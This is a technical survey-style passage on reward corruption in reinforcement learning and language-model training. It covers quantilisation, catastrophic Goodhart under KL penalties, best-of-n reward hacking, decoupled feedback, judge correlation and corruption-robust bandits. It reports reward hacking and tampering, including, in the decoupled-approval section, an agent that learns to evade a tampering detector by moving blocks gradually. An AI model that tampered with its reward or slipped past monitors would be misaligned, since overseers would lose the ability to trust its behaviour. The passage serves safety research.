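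The agent is protected by spreading its choice over many states, and choosing at random is one way to do that. If moving between rooms takes no time, a robot that visits all the acceptable rooms in turn gets the same average reward as one that picks a room at random and stays there. The first robot also avoids the small chance of spending its whole lifetime in a corrupt room.

Common exploration methods spread the agent's choices over actions rather than states. An ε-greedy agent usually takes the action it rates highest, but takes a random one a small fraction of the time. A softmax agent takes each action with a probability that rises exponentially with the action's estimated value. In the environment of Everitt and colleagues where all but one of the actions lead to a corrupt state, both methods do even worse than completely random choice, because the corrupt state looks slightly better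 than the good one. A quantilising agent with a threshold of 1/2 or less picks each of the two good-looking states half the time, so its regret is about half the maximum.

The difference arises because Taylor's guarantee limits the agent's harm only relative to the trusted distribution, so it is useless if that distribution usually leads to harm. Here, a uniform distribution over actions usually leads to harm, but one over states does not.

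### When the agent cannot stay in one place

In most tasks, an agent can't earn reward by staying in one state, so it has to choose among policies instead of states. Picking at random from the policies with the highest observed reward isn't safe, because many of them may pass through the same corrupt state. The agent must choose among policies that get their reward from different states.

The general quantilising agent does this by measuring how much each state contributes to each policy's reward. Suppose a policy cycles through four rooms, two of which give a reward of 1. It spends a quarter of its time in each room, so each of those two contributes 0.25, for an average reward of 0.5. The agent looks for policies whose supporting sets of states don't overlap, where each state in a set contributes at least δ divided by the number of states in that set. It then draws a state at random from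 all these sets and follows the policy that the state supports. A policy that relies on many states is therefore more likely to be chosen than one that relies on a single, possibly corrupt state.

Theorem 28 bounds the regret per step by 1 − δ(1 − q/N), where N is the total number of states in all the sets. This looks like the earlier bound, but δ is now a policy's average reward over all its steps, including those spent travelling. If the robot needs nine steps to get from one rewarding room to the next, δ can't exceed 0.1, so the bound is at least 0.9. But the best policy in such a house may earn only 0.1 per step. No policy could then have a regret above 0.1, and the bound would be uninformative. The bound is weak because it compares every policy with a reward of 1 on every step.

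Everitt and colleagues present this agent only as a theoretical device. The agent has to estimate the value of every policy that assigns a fixed action to each state. On a grid of 25 tiles with five actions, there are 5²⁵, or about 3 × 10¹⁷, such policies.

"Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel" speculates about how quantilisation would work in its opening examples. Circling in the lagoon scored about 20 percent more than finishing the boat race, so a threshold 20 percent below the maximum might include many winning routes. This helps only if those routes outnumber the ways of circling. An agent that takes over its own reward channel might earn far more than it could by doing its intended task, so the threshold would have to be much lower. However, taking over the channel may require a rare and very deliberate sequence of actions.

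### The grid experiment

The researchers tested the simple quantilising agent in the same grid world where Q-learning settled on the corrupt tile. Along with the corrupt tile, the grid had one, two or four goal tiles with a true reward of 0.9. They tried thresholds of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, where 0.8 is the recommended value for one corrupt tile in 25. The table shows the average true reward after a million steps, with the standard deviation over 100 runs for the quantilising agents. The last row is calculated from the agent's definition.

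| Agent | 1 goal tile | 2 goal tiles | 4 goal tiles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 0.009 | 0.031 | 0.009 |
| Softmax Q-learning | 0.035 | 0.074 | 0.111 |
| Quantilising, δ = 0.2 | 0.378 ± 0.35 | 0.594 ± 0.43 | 0.738 ± 0.35 |
| Quantilising, δ = 0.5 | 0.133 ± 0.27 | 0.621 ± 0.42 | 0.666 ± 0.39 |
| Quantilising, δ = 0.8 | 0.049 ± 0.18 | 0.504 ± 0.45 | 0.765 ± 0.32 |
| Prediction for any of these δ | 0.45 | 0.60 | 0.72 |

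The quantilising agents earned far more true reward than Q-learning in almost every case, with similar observed reward. The standard deviations are large because each run depends on a single random choice of tile. An agent that picks a goal tile earns about 0.9 true reward per step from then on, while one that picks the corrupt tile earns none.

The differences between thresholds are harder to explain. Every tile's observed reward is 0.1, 0.9 or 1, so all three thresholds select the goals and the corrupt tile. With k goal tiles, the agent should therefore pick a goal with probability k/(k + 1). The results for two and four goal tiles fit this prediction, apart from differences small enough to be chance. With one goal tile and δ = 0.8, the agent should have reached the goal in about half of the runs, but the average of 0.049 corresponds to about 5 runs in 100. Chance can't account for that,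 so the program must have differed from the definition in some way.

The experiment also does not test Theorem 23, because the grid breaks the assumption that high rewards are common. The assumption requires at least 13 of the 25 tiles to have a true reward of 0.5 or more, but at most four do. With a single goal tile, an agent that followed the definition exactly would have a regret of 0.45 per step, above the theorem's bound of 0.36.

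### Staying close to a base model

Developers of language models also limit how hard a model pursues its reward. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, they train a reward model on people's judgements and use its scores as the observed reward. To keep the language model in the region where the scores are reliable, they subtract a penalty for moving away from the base model, the one they started with. Training maximises

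E[R̂] − β·KL(π ‖ π₀)

where π₀ is the base model, β sets the strength of the penalty, and the KL divergence is

KL(π ‖ π₀) = Σ π(y) log(π(y)/π₀(y))

The sum is over all answers y. It equals the average, over the trained model's answers, of the logarithm of the factor by which training changed each answer's probability.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that this penalty can fail completely. The title refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. They treat the observed reward as the true reward plus an error. The observed reward is heavy-tailed if the probability of very large values under the base model falls more slowly than any exponential. If it is, then for any level of reward and any limit on the KL divergence from the base model, some policy reaches that average reward within that limit.

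The policy behaves like the base model almost all the time, but makes answers with an observed reward above some level t slightly more common, so that their total probability is c/t. Each such answer scores at least t, so together they add about c or more to the average. The cost in KL is roughly

(c/t) log((c/t)/P(R̂ > t))

where P is the probability under the base model. The table takes c = 10 and compares a heavy tail, where P is 1/t³, with a light one, where it is e⁻ᵗ.

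| Level t | New probability of exceeding t | KL with heavy tail | KL with light tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.01 | 0.15 | 9.9 |
| 100,000 | 0.0001 | 0.0024 | 10.0 |
| 10,000,000 | 0.000001 | 0.00003 | 10.0 |

With the heavy tail, the policy gains at least 10 in average reward while its KL divergence from the base model shrinks towards zero, but with the light tail the divergence doesn't shrink. If the true reward is light-tailed and the error accounts for the extreme scores, then as the KL divergence goes to zero, the average true reward returns to the base model's level, however high the observed reward. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart.

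The result is more hopeful for light-tailed errors that are independent of the true reward. If the true reward has no upper limit, its average provably grows without bound as developers relax the penalty. Even with heavy-tailed errors, the harmful policies are only one family among many with high reward, and the details of training determine which policy is found.

A quantiliser with p = 0.1 would rule out the policy in the first row of the table. That policy raises the probability of extreme answers from one in a billion to one in a hundred, a factor of ten million, whereas the quantiliser raises no probability by more than a factor of 10. By KL divergence, though, the quantiliser is less cautious, at log 10, or 2.3, compared with 0.15 for the policy. The two measures disagree because quantilisation limits the largest change in probability, while KL divergence averages the changes, so a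 huge change to very rare answers adds little to it.

Kwa and colleagues also study an agent that picks at random among all outcomes with an observed reward above a threshold t. This agent is a quantiliser whose p shrinks as t rises. If the error is independent of the true reward and has a sufficiently heavier tail, the average true reward of the selected outcomes falls back to the average over all outcomes as t grows, because nearly all outcomes above a very high threshold are there due to their error.

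### How heavy the tails are in practice

Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in two open reward models. One of them, Starling 7B-alpha, scored 16,000 texts written by a Llama chat model, and the scores roughly followed a normal distribution, which is light-tailed. Random strings of tokens gave less clear results. They also searched for strings with extreme scores. Producing the highest-scoring string 1 percent of the time would have required a KL divergence of 13.35 and raised the average reward by less than 0.03, so the attack from the proof would not have worked.

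Light tails do not guarantee safety, because in practice the error is probably not independent of the true reward. In one of Kwa and colleagues' examples, the true reward follows a bell curve around 0. The reward model is exact for answers worth less than −1 or more than 1, and adds widely scattered, mean-zero errors to the rest. Nearly all the answers that score above a high threshold are worth between −1 and 1 and have large positive errors, even though the model is unbiased at every level of quality.

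A bounded reward rules out catastrophic Goodhart because no rare answer can score high enough to dominate the average. *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (2025) uses a bounded reward, the estimated probability that people would prefer the answer to a reference answer. Bounding has a drawback if the true reward is heavy-tailed. For example, a trading program with capped rewards receives the same penalty for every loss beyond the cap. Bounding also doesn't solve the corrupt reward problem, in which all rewards already lie between 0 and 1.

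Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, replace the KL divergence with the Rényi divergence,

D_α = (1/(α − 1)) log Σ π(y) (π(y)/π₀(y))^(α − 1)

which gives more weight to large changes in probability as α rises. It approaches KL as α falls to 1, and the logarithm of the largest change as α goes to infinity. For the heavy-tailed policies in the table, the divergence of order 2 is 11.5 at t = 1,000 and 16.1 at t = 100,000, so it rises where KL falls.

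The best policy under a limit on Rényi divergence from the base model gives no probability to answers with rewards below some threshold t. It multiplies the base model's probability for each answer above t by a factor proportional to (R̂ − t)^(1/(α − 1)). As α grows, the exponent goes to zero and this factor becomes the same for all answers above the threshold, as in quantilisation. Quantilisation is thus one extreme of a family that approaches the KL penalty as α approaches 1.

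Zhang and colleagues prove that limiting the Rényi divergence keeps the observed reward finite for a class of heavy tails that fall like exp(−t^θ), with θ below 1. The proof does not cover power laws such as 1/t³, or the true reward. To study the true reward, they trained a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters on scores from a small reward model, raised to powers of up to 10 to make the tails heavier, and used a stronger reward model to stand in for the true reward. With a KL penalty, the stronger model's score rose and then collapsed as training moved the Qwen model further from the base, whereas with Rényi penalties of order 2 to 10 the score rose and levelled off. However, the Rényi runs also had a stronger penalty, because all runs used the same penalty coefficient β and the Rényi divergence at these orders is never smaller than KL.

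### Limits on selection in language models and robots

A developer can also limit optimisation without training. In best-of-n selection, a model writes n answers and a program returns the one with the highest observed reward. This makes no answer more than n times as likely as it is under the model alone, so Taylor's bound on the expected cost holds with n in place of 1/p.

Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, prove that the average true reward changes direction at most once as n grows. If it rises and then falls, they give an algorithm to find the n at the peak. The algorithm needs examples with both observed and true rewards, a kind of information that the agents in Theorem 16 lack. They also study a softer version that draws one of the n answers at random, with higher-scoring answers more likely to be drawn.

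*Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking* (Khattar, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested both versions on simulated robot arms. The robot's policy proposed up to 75 short sequences of movements at a time, and a simulator with deliberate errors scored them for progress and safety. Across 60 tasks and three kinds of error, increasing the number of candidates from 1 to 75 raised the average rate of safe completion from 43.8 to 47.0 percent. With an accurate simulator, it rose to 49.8 percent. On some tasks, however, the rate fell with more candidates. For handing over a can of soda, it dropped from 50 percent with 5 candidates to 10 percent with 75.

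The next table shows the percentage of tasks completed safely with 75 candidates. It compares always taking the top-scoring candidate with the best soft setting that Khattar and colleagues highlight for each kind of error.

| Error in the simulator | Highest score | Soft selection |
|---|---|---|
| Arm responds too weakly | 48.7 | 53.0 |
| Arm responds too strongly | 47.8 | 52.2 |
| Random errors in object positions | 44.5 | 45.8 |

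Each figure is based on 600 runs, so gains of one to four points could partly be due to chance, especially since the best setting differs between kinds of error. Softmax failed in the example with the corrupt state, but it helps here because the candidates come from a policy that already behaves reasonably well.

Khattar and colleagues also tried discarding every candidate movement that the simulator predicted to be unsafe. When they applied this rule to saved decisions with errors in the object positions, it selected an unsafe movement 95 times with 5 candidates and 161 times with 75. The simulator had predicted all of these movements to be safe, so no rule based only on its predictions could have identified them as unsafe.

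Opinions differ on whether quantilisation is worthwhile. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) predicts that it won't be a worthwhile safeguard, because it restricts an agent's planning everywhere, including where the reward is accurate. *Embedded Agency* (2019) warns that making the threshold more selective seems to improve performance while the risk grows, until the agent fails, possibly without warning. MIRI notes that ordinary quantilisers do badly in repeated games. The guarantee weakens quickly with repetition, since an agent that quantilises separately at each of ten steps with p = 0.1 can make some sequences of actions 10¹⁰ times as likely.

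*From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) lowers the scores of answers for which the reward estimate is uncertain, rather than keeping the selected answers close to the base model's usual ones. This can work when a reward model is accurate on typical answers and wrong mainly on unusual ones, because an answer's unusualness then provides evidence of corruption that the score alone does not.

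## Checking rewards against other evidence

A quantilising agent limits the damage from corrupt states without identifying them. It can't identify them if every state is self-observing, meaning that the agent can observe a state's reward only from that state. The agent could do much better if it also received evidence about the shower while it was in the kitchen or the hall, provided that the fault in the shower did not distort that evidence too.

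### Reports about other states

Everitt and colleagues call such evidence decoupled feedback. In each state s, the agent receives a report on a randomly chosen state s′, which may be s itself. The report R̂_s(s′) gives a reward for s′, or is blank if the agent can't learn about s′ from s. In ordinary reinforcement learning, all reports about other states are blank. With decoupled feedback, a corrupt state is one in which the agent receives false reports, whichever state they describe. A robot whose sensor fails in the shower can therefore still get an accurate report about the shower when the robot is in the kitchen.

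The paper's example has two states with rewards of 0 or 1, and the agent knows that at most one state is corrupt.

| Feedback | Reports received in state 1 | Reports received in state 2 | Possible true rewards of states 1 and 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | State 1 is worth 0 | State 2 is worth 1 | 0 and 0, 0 and 1, or 1 and 1 |
| Decoupled | State 1 is worth 0, state 2 is worth 1 | State 1 is worth 0, state 2 is worth 1 | 0 and 1 |

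With ordinary feedback, either reading could be false but not both, which leaves three possibilities. With decoupled feedback, any other pair of true rewards would mean that both states were corrupt, so the reports must be right. (The ordinary agent could still choose well here, because state 2 is at least as good as state 1 in all three cases. It loses this advantage if both states may be corrupt.)

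Two states are enough here only because their reports agree. If the reports on state 2 were 0 in one state and 1 in the other, the agent would know that one state was corrupt but not which one.

### When a majority vote finds the true reward

Theorem 19 gives the general condition. Suppose at most q states are corrupt and the agent can get from any state to any other. Suppose also that for every state s′, the agent can learn about s′ either

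- in at least one safe state, or
- in more than 2q states.

Then some policy learns the true reward of every state in a finite expected number of steps.

The proof first shows that the reports are enough to determine the true reward of any state s′. A report from a safe state is correct by assumption. If there is no such report, there are at least 2q + 1 reports on s′, of which at most q are false. The remaining q + 1 or more all give the true reward, so the majority is right even if all the false reports agree. The proof then shows that the agent can collect every report by moving at random. It eventually visits each state many times, and each visit has a 1 in |S| chance of producing a report on a given s′, where |S| is the number of states.

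The five-room house from the previous section shows how the vote works. In the swapped house, the true reward is 1 in the hall and 0.2 in the shower, but the sensors in those rooms show the two values swapped. Suppose the robot now receives reports on both rooms wherever it is.

| Robot's location | Report on the hall | Report on the shower |
|---|---|---|
| Hall (corrupt) | 0.2 | 1 |
| Study | 1 | 0.2 |
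| Kitchen | 1 | 0.2 |
| Bedroom | 1 | 0.2 |
| Shower (corrupt) | 0.2 | 1 |

With q = 2, five reports are just enough, because four could have split evenly. The robot goes to the hall and earns 1 per step, whereas the agent that trusted the shower's reading had a regret of 0.8 per step. Everitt and colleagues add that slightly weaker conditions would be enough, because the agent can identify corrupt states along the way and then ignore them. Here the vote on the hall reveals both corrupt rooms, so for any further question the robot needs only one report from a room other than those two.

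The theorem's bound on the learning time is 4D|A|^(2D)|S|³ steps, where |S| is the number of states, |A| is the number of actions, and D is the longest expected travel time between any two states by the best route. For a grid of 25 tiles with five actions and a D of 8, this is about 8 × 10¹⁶ steps. The bound is this large because the proof relies on a random walk following a good route by chance. An agent that learned how to get from one state to another would need far fewer steps.

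Once the agent knows the true rewards, only an ordinary learning problem remains. Under the same conditions, the average regret per step of the CR agent, which maximises expected true reward, falls to zero (Theorem 20). Without decoupled feedback, the same agent's regret could approach 1 − 1/n per step with n risky states. The proof compares the CR agent with one that collects reports until it knows the true rewards and then runs UCRL2. This second agent loses a fixed amount of reward while collecting reports, and its regret after that grows only like √(t log t) over t steps. The CR agent has the lowest expected regret under its own prior, which gives every environment some probability. If its regret grew in proportion to t in even one environment, the other agent would eventually have a lower expected regret, a contradiction.

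### Which kinds of feedback qualify

Ordinary reinforcement learning meets the condition only if there is no corruption, since the agent learns about each state only when it is in that state. Everitt and colleagues compare ordinary reinforcement learning with three alternatives.

One approach is to let the agent learn what people value from stories, such as news reports, novels and films. A story can describe almost any state, and the agent can receive it almost anywhere, so the number of places where the agent can learn about a given state can easily exceed 2q. The theorem assumes that the agent can turn a story into a reward for a particular state, which is itself a hard problem.

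In semi-supervised reinforcement learning, a supervisor also carefully evaluates a situation from time to time. One evaluation per situation is enough if the supervisor does this when the robot is back in the laboratory, which is a safe state. Everitt and colleagues consider stories and supervisor evaluations the safest of the methods they compare, and they think combining sources is even safer.

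Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, in which the agent watches a person who knows the true reward, is less secure. The person's action in a state is evidence only about the states that the action can soon lead to, so the agent may be able to learn about any one state from only a few states. Some safety researchers had thought this method immune to corruption, because the agent treats what it perceives only as evidence and gains nothing by distorting it. Others had thought it as vulnerable as ordinary reinforcement learning.

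The paper's counterexample is the agent described earlier, which stays in state 2 forever because it misperceives the person's choices there. In state 1, the person's action doesn't affect where the agent goes next and so reveals no preference. All the evidence therefore comes from state 2, the corrupt state, and one state is not enough when q is 1. So the method can fail, but the example is much more contrived than a faulty shower sensor, and Everitt and colleagues conclude that such agents may be less vulnerable than ordinary ones.

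### Errors that all judges share

The vote relies on the assumption that errors depend on where the agent is, not on what it asks about. This is plausible for a sensor that fails when wet, but not for a supervisor who wrongly believes that a room is clean once the dirt is under the carpet. That supervisor will give the same wrong answer everywhere, so every place where the agent can ask is corrupt. Everitt and colleagues accept this limit and recommend other assumptions for a supervisor's misjudgements.

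The boat race also violates the premise. The fault lies in the choice of score, so the score for circling in the lagoon would be just as high if the agent learned it elsewhere on the course. A person watching the boat would notice that it never finishes, but that is a different kind of evidence from the score.

Adding judges helps only if they make different mistakes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine language models from seven developers judge 1,000 pairs of sentences, deciding whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. The correct label was the one that most of 100 people had chosen. The average correlation φ between two models' errors was 0.39. A standard formula from survey statistics turns this into the number of independent votes that k judges are worth:

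k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

For nine judges, the result is 2.18. However many judges a developer adds, it cannot exceed 1/φ, or about 2.6.

The panel of nine judges reached 72.0 percent accuracy by majority vote, while its best member reached 71.8 percent alone. Independent judges with the same individual error patterns would have reached about 94 percent. All nine judges were wrong on 51 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. When all nine agreed, they were still wrong 9.1 percent of the time. Some of these items are ambiguous, so the majority of 100 people is not always a clear standard. But in a second test, where the judges picked the better of two responses, the panel was still worth only two independent votes, and its 92.7 percent accuracy was below the 95.5 percent of its best member.

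Theorem 19 allows correlated errors but requires true reports to outnumber false ones on every question, and this panel's vote was wrong on 28 percent of them. Choosing judges from different companies barely helped, because errors were only slightly more correlated between models from the same company than between models from different ones. Asking the models to reason step by step raised the correlation to 0.46. Kohli also tried weighting the votes, but the stable methods closed at most 11 percent of the gap between this panel and one whose judges err independently. Gupta and Joshi report that another method, which models the shared causes of judges' errors, beat majority voting on most benchmarks. Nobody has tested either weighted voting or this method during reinforcement learning.

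### Comparing a state with its neighbours

An agent with no second source of feedback can still check a reading if it knows something about how true rewards vary. Mancuso and colleagues assume that they vary smoothly. The designers supply a distance d(x, y) between any two states, and the true rewards must satisfy

|R(x) − R(y)| ≤ d(x, y)

Two observed rewards conflict if they differ by more than this distance. At least one of them must then be false, but the conflict alone doesn't show which. We can tell if we also assume that every corrupt state has more conflicts with uncorrupted states than any uncorrupted state has in total. The authors call such corruption "spiky".

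Their algorithm ranks the states by number of conflicts and works down from the top. It marks a state as corrupt if the state conflicts with any unmarked state, and stops at the first state that does not. This finds exactly the corrupt states. Under the second assumption, they are all at the top of the list, and each still conflicts with uncorrupted states when the algorithm reaches it. Once they are all marked, the algorithm stops, because uncorrupted states never conflict with each other.

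One of their test environments is a grid of 25 tiles. The goal, in the top left corner, is worth 10, and rewards fall gradually to 6 along the far edges. The top right and bottom left corners are also worth 6, but the agent observes a reward of 11 there. When distance is measured in moves between tiles, each corrupt corner conflicts with eight tiles, and no other tile conflicts with more than two.

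The agent then replaces each corrupt reading with the lowest true reward that smoothness allows. For the top right corner, this is 6, because its neighbour worth 7 is one move away. Mancuso and colleagues prove that if at least one optimal policy avoids every corrupt state, an agent that plans with these replacements will find an optimal policy. The replacements are never higher than the true rewards, so they can't make a bad policy look better than it is. They also don't change the reward of the policy that avoids the corrupt states.

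In practice, the agent can't rank every state before it starts, so the researchers applied the algorithm to the states visited in each episode. This is reliable only if corrupt states stand out within every possible episode, which is a stronger assumption. The researchers trained PPO on the grid with corrupt corners and on a version with two more corrupt tiles on the way to the goal.

| Rewards used in training | Average observed reward | Average true reward | Episodes, corners only | Episodes, extra corrupt tiles |
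|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observed | 73 | 48 | 5,421 | 4,194 |
| Observed, with detection | 64 | 64 | 57,000 | 94,380 |
| True | 64 | 64 | 31,410 | 45,310 |

Without detection, the agent quickly learned to go straight to a corrupt corner. With detection, it did as well as an agent trained on the true rewards, but took 1.81 and 2.08 times as many episodes. Mancuso and colleagues attribute the delay to smaller differences in reward between the best policy and other policies, and warn that the episode counts are noisy. The method still worked on the second grid, even though the best route there passes through corrupt tiles, which breaks the condition of their proof.

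The distance is hard to choose. In Everitt and colleagues' grid, the good tile shows 0.9, the corrupt one shows 1 and the empty tiles show 0.1, so the good tile stands out almost as sharply as the corrupt one. The designers would need a distance between neighbours that permits a jump of 0.8 but not one of 0.9. The method also fails if corruption spreads smoothly over a whole region. But a supervisor with limited time can still use the smoothness bounds to find the state where learning the true reward would most reduce the possible regret.

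### Rating actions that the agent does not take

Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, apply decoupling to actions. At each step, a supervisor rates an action by how good its long-term consequences would be, so the agent only has to choose the action with the highest rating. The agent draws two actions independently from its policy. It takes one, asks the supervisor to rate the other, and learns only from that rating.

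Suppose cleaning deserves a rating of 1 and pressing a button deserves 0, but pressing the button adds 10 to the agent's next rating. If the agent requests a rating for the action it takes, it receives 1 for cleaning and 10 for pressing the button, so it learns to press the button. Now suppose the agent chooses the action it takes and the action it requests a rating for independently, with equal probability of cleaning or pressing the button each time. Its ratings for cleaning are then 1 or 11, depending on whether it pressed the button, and average 6. Its ratings for pressing the button are 0 or 10, and average 5. The average for cleaning is higher by 1, which is the true difference.

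The proof assumes that tampering adds the same amount c to the rating of every action the agent might ask about. Write δ(s, k) for the true rating of action k in state s. A policy-gradient method changes the policy in proportion to the rating times ∇log π(k | s), the direction that makes action k more likely. The expected update is

E[(δ(s, k) + c) ∇log π(k | s)] = E[δ(s, k) ∇log π(k | s)] + E[c] · E[∇log π(k | s)]

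The last term splits into a product because the agent draws the two actions independently, so c does not depend on k. The product's second factor is zero because the action probabilities always sum to 1. The rest is the update that the agent would make without tampering. Unlike Theorem 19, this result sets no limit on the number of corrupt states, but it allows only one simple form of error.

Uesato and colleagues tested the method in a simulated 3D world where the agent collects apples. The distance between two movable blocks represents the feedback, so the agent can change the feedback by pushing a block.

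| Method | Episodes with tampering | Average true return |
|---|---|---|
| Standard reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| Standard, with a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Approval, policy gradient | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradient | 6% | 13.7 |
| Standard, trained on true rewards | 6% | 14.8 |

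Most of the improvement came from using approval, which gives the agent no reason to set up opportunities for later tampering. Decoupling cut the remaining tampering by more than half. In the policy-gradient case, tampering fell to the level of an agent with nothing to gain from it. The detector, a neural network, had caught all tampering in tests on an agent that was not trained against it. The agent trained against the detector learned to move each block a little at a time and tampered undetected in 46 percent of episodes.

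The ratings in this experiment came from a network trained on true rewards, so they were more consistent than a person's would be. The paper also describes its assumption about errors as too strong for many real settings. The assumption fails if an action raises specifically its own rating, for example if an assistant persuades its user that being persuaded is good for them.

### Occasional trusted checks

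Developers of language models often have a verifier they trust but can't practically use for every answer. It plays a similar role to a safe state. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained models on arithmetic with verifiers that wrongly accept certain kinds of answer, such as those containing a particular word. Depending on the error, accuracy levelled off too early or collapsed. They then replaced the faulty verifier with a perfect one at regular intervals.

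Where accuracy had levelled off, a perfect check on one step in ten restored most of the lost progress, though learning was slower. Where accuracy had collapsed, infrequent checks only slowed the collapse, and preventing it required a perfect check on every second step. In most cases, the models still produced the feature that the faulty verifier rewarded, but learned to combine it with correct reasoning. The faulty verifier then accepted every answer, and because equal rewards provide no learning signal, the models learned only from the perfect checks.

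Rare checks can fail, perhaps because they give right answers only a small advantage. If a share f of the steps use the perfect verifier, a wrong answer containing the rewarded word earns 1 − f on average, and a right answer containing it earns 1. The advantage is therefore f, or only 0.1 when a tenth of the steps are checked. A model that has stopped producing right answers also gets 0 for every answer on the checked steps, so it learns nothing from them. The agent in Theorem 19 would instead use the trusted reports to identify and discard the false ones.

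Which answers a developer checks also matters. Some models train on labels they generate themselves, such as the most common answer among several attempts, and this training often collapses. *When Self-Belief Misleads* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proposes obtaining true labels for a small, deliberately chosen set of problems. Gupta and Joshi report that true labels for 20 percent of the problems prevented collapse when the method chose the problems, but not when they were chosen at random.

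*JURY-RL* (Chen, Fu and colleagues, 2026) checks the most common answer with a formal proof. The model attempts each mathematics problem eight times. A separate system then translates the problem and the most common answer into Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, and looks for a proof. If it finds one, the attempts with that answer receive a reward of 1. If not, the method gives the most common answer a reward close to zero and compares the others with each other. For example, if five attempts give answer A, two give B and one gives C, the rewards are about 0 for A, 0.11 for B and −0.20 for C. B receives a positive reward because it is more common than C, although it has not been verified.

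The table shows average scores on nine benchmarks. In the last row, the method rewards the most common answer even when it finds no proof.

| Reward | Qwen3-1.7B | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| True answers | 35.6 | 31.5 | 43.9 |
| Most common answer | 32.6 | 30.9 | 41.4 |
| JURY-RL | 35.4 | 31.9 | 43.9 |
| Proof check, otherwise most common answer | 28.3 | 30.6 | 34.2 |

JURY-RL matched training on true answers and beat plain majority voting by 1 to 3 points. The researchers take the last row as evidence that rewarding an unproved majority is harmful. By their formula, however, the method in that row rewards the most common answer whether or not there is a proof. That makes it the same as plain majority voting, yet their scores differ by up to 7 points. Unless the programs differed in some way the paper does not describe, repeated runs of one method can vary by more than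 JURY-RL's advantage over majority voting.

The proof check also makes mistakes. Of the answers it accepted in training, 84.5 percent were correct, compared with 75.9 percent for a language model acting as judge. But it accepted only 88.0 percent of the correct answers, while the language model accepted 96.1 percent. Lean guarantees only that a proof establishes the formal statement, and the translation into that statement can be wrong.

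## Corruption with a limited total budget

A *corruption budget* limits how much errors can change rewards in total over a run, but not which states or actions they affect. Reports from other states can expose a permanent fault, but the agent may not need them if the fault is temporary, because it can keep sampling after the errors stop.

*Stochastic bandits robust to adversarial corruptions* (Lykouris, Mirrokni and Paes Leme, 2018) introduced the idea of a limited total corruption budget for bandit problems with K actions. One of its examples is click fraud. A website chooses which ad to show and earns money when a visitor clicks on it. A bot can make a competitor's ad seem unpopular by repeatedly running searches that bring up the ad and never clicking on it.

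In each of T rounds, every action has a random true reward between 0 and 1. An adversary sees these rewards, the agent's earlier choices and the probability of each action in this round, and may change any of the rewards. The agent then picks an action and observes its reward. The budget C limits the sum, over all rounds, of the largest change to any action's reward:

Σ maxₐ |r̂ₜ(a) − rₜ(a)| ≤ C

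C is a single number here, not a matrix or a function as in earlier sections. Changing a reward from 1 to 0 uses one unit of the budget.

### How a few early changes mislead an agent

Algorithms for uncorrupted random rewards often make their main decisions early. Active arm elimination, for example, tries all the actions in turn and puts a margin of error of about √(log T / n) around the average of each action's n observed rewards. It permanently drops an action when its range lies entirely below another's.

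Suppose visitors click on one ad 90 percent of the time and on another 50 percent of the time, over a million rounds. The adversary erases every early click on the better ad. After the algorithm has shown each ad 222 times, the better ad's average is 0 and the other's is about 0.5. The margins are just under 0.25, so the algorithm drops the better ad. The adversary has changed about 200 rewards, or 0.02 percent of the total. The agent loses an average of 0.4 clicks per round in almost every remaining round, for a regret of about 400,000.

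If C is known, the agent can use wider margins. Corruption can shift the average of n readings by at most C/n, so adding C/n to each margin prevents corruption from making the agent drop the best action. With C = 200, the agent drops the worse ad after about 2,400 readings of each, and its regret is about 970. The wider margins also slow the agent down when rewards are clean, because it then needs about 1,800 readings of each ad instead of 350.

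### Learners at different sampling rates

Lykouris and colleagues reduce this loss by running two learners together. A fast learner uses the ordinary margins, and a slow one takes over in a random 1/C of the rounds. The adversary has to act before this random choice, so only about one unit of corruption reaches the slow learner on average, and it can learn almost as if the rewards were clean. Whenever the slow learner drops an action, the fast learner must drop it too. If this leaves the fast learner with no actions, the agent uses one that the slow learner still allows, which lets it recover from a mistaken elimination.

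If C is unknown, the agent runs about log₂ T learners and picks the ℓ-th with probability 2^(−ℓ) in each round. For C = 200, the eighth learner acts about once in 256 rounds, so it receives less than one unit of corruption on average. However, it needs about (log T)/Δ² observations to drop an action that is worse than the best by Δ, and it waits about 256 rounds for each one. During that time, the learners picked more often may keep choosing the bad action. Corruption therefore multiplies the ordinary regret, and the bound is KC Σ 1/Δ up to logarithmic factors, where the sum runs over the inferior actions.

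### From a product to a sum

Gupta, Koren and Talwar (2019), in *Better Algorithms for Stochastic Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions*, replaced this product with a sum. Their algorithm, BARBAR, never drops an action permanently. It divides the run into epochs that grow roughly fourfold and uses only the previous epoch's rewards to estimate how far each action falls short of the best one. It then tries an action with an estimated shortfall of Δ̂ about 1/Δ̂² times. An action that looked bad because of corruption still gets a few tries, and the old errors soon lose their influence. The adversary needs about four times as much corruption in each new epoch to cause the same distortion.

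BARBAR's regret is of order KC + Σ 1/Δ. Gupta and colleagues also show that no algorithm can avoid regret proportional to C, even if it knows C. Suppose one action always gives a reward of 1 and the other always gives 0. In each of the first 2C rounds, the adversary swaps the two rewards with probability one half, which uses C units of its budget on average and makes the actions look identical. Whatever the agent does, in at least one of the two possible arrangements it picks the worse action at least half the time during these rounds, and loses about C. The no-free-lunch theorem also uses a pair of cases that the agent can't tell apart, but here the agent can tell them apart once the budget runs out.

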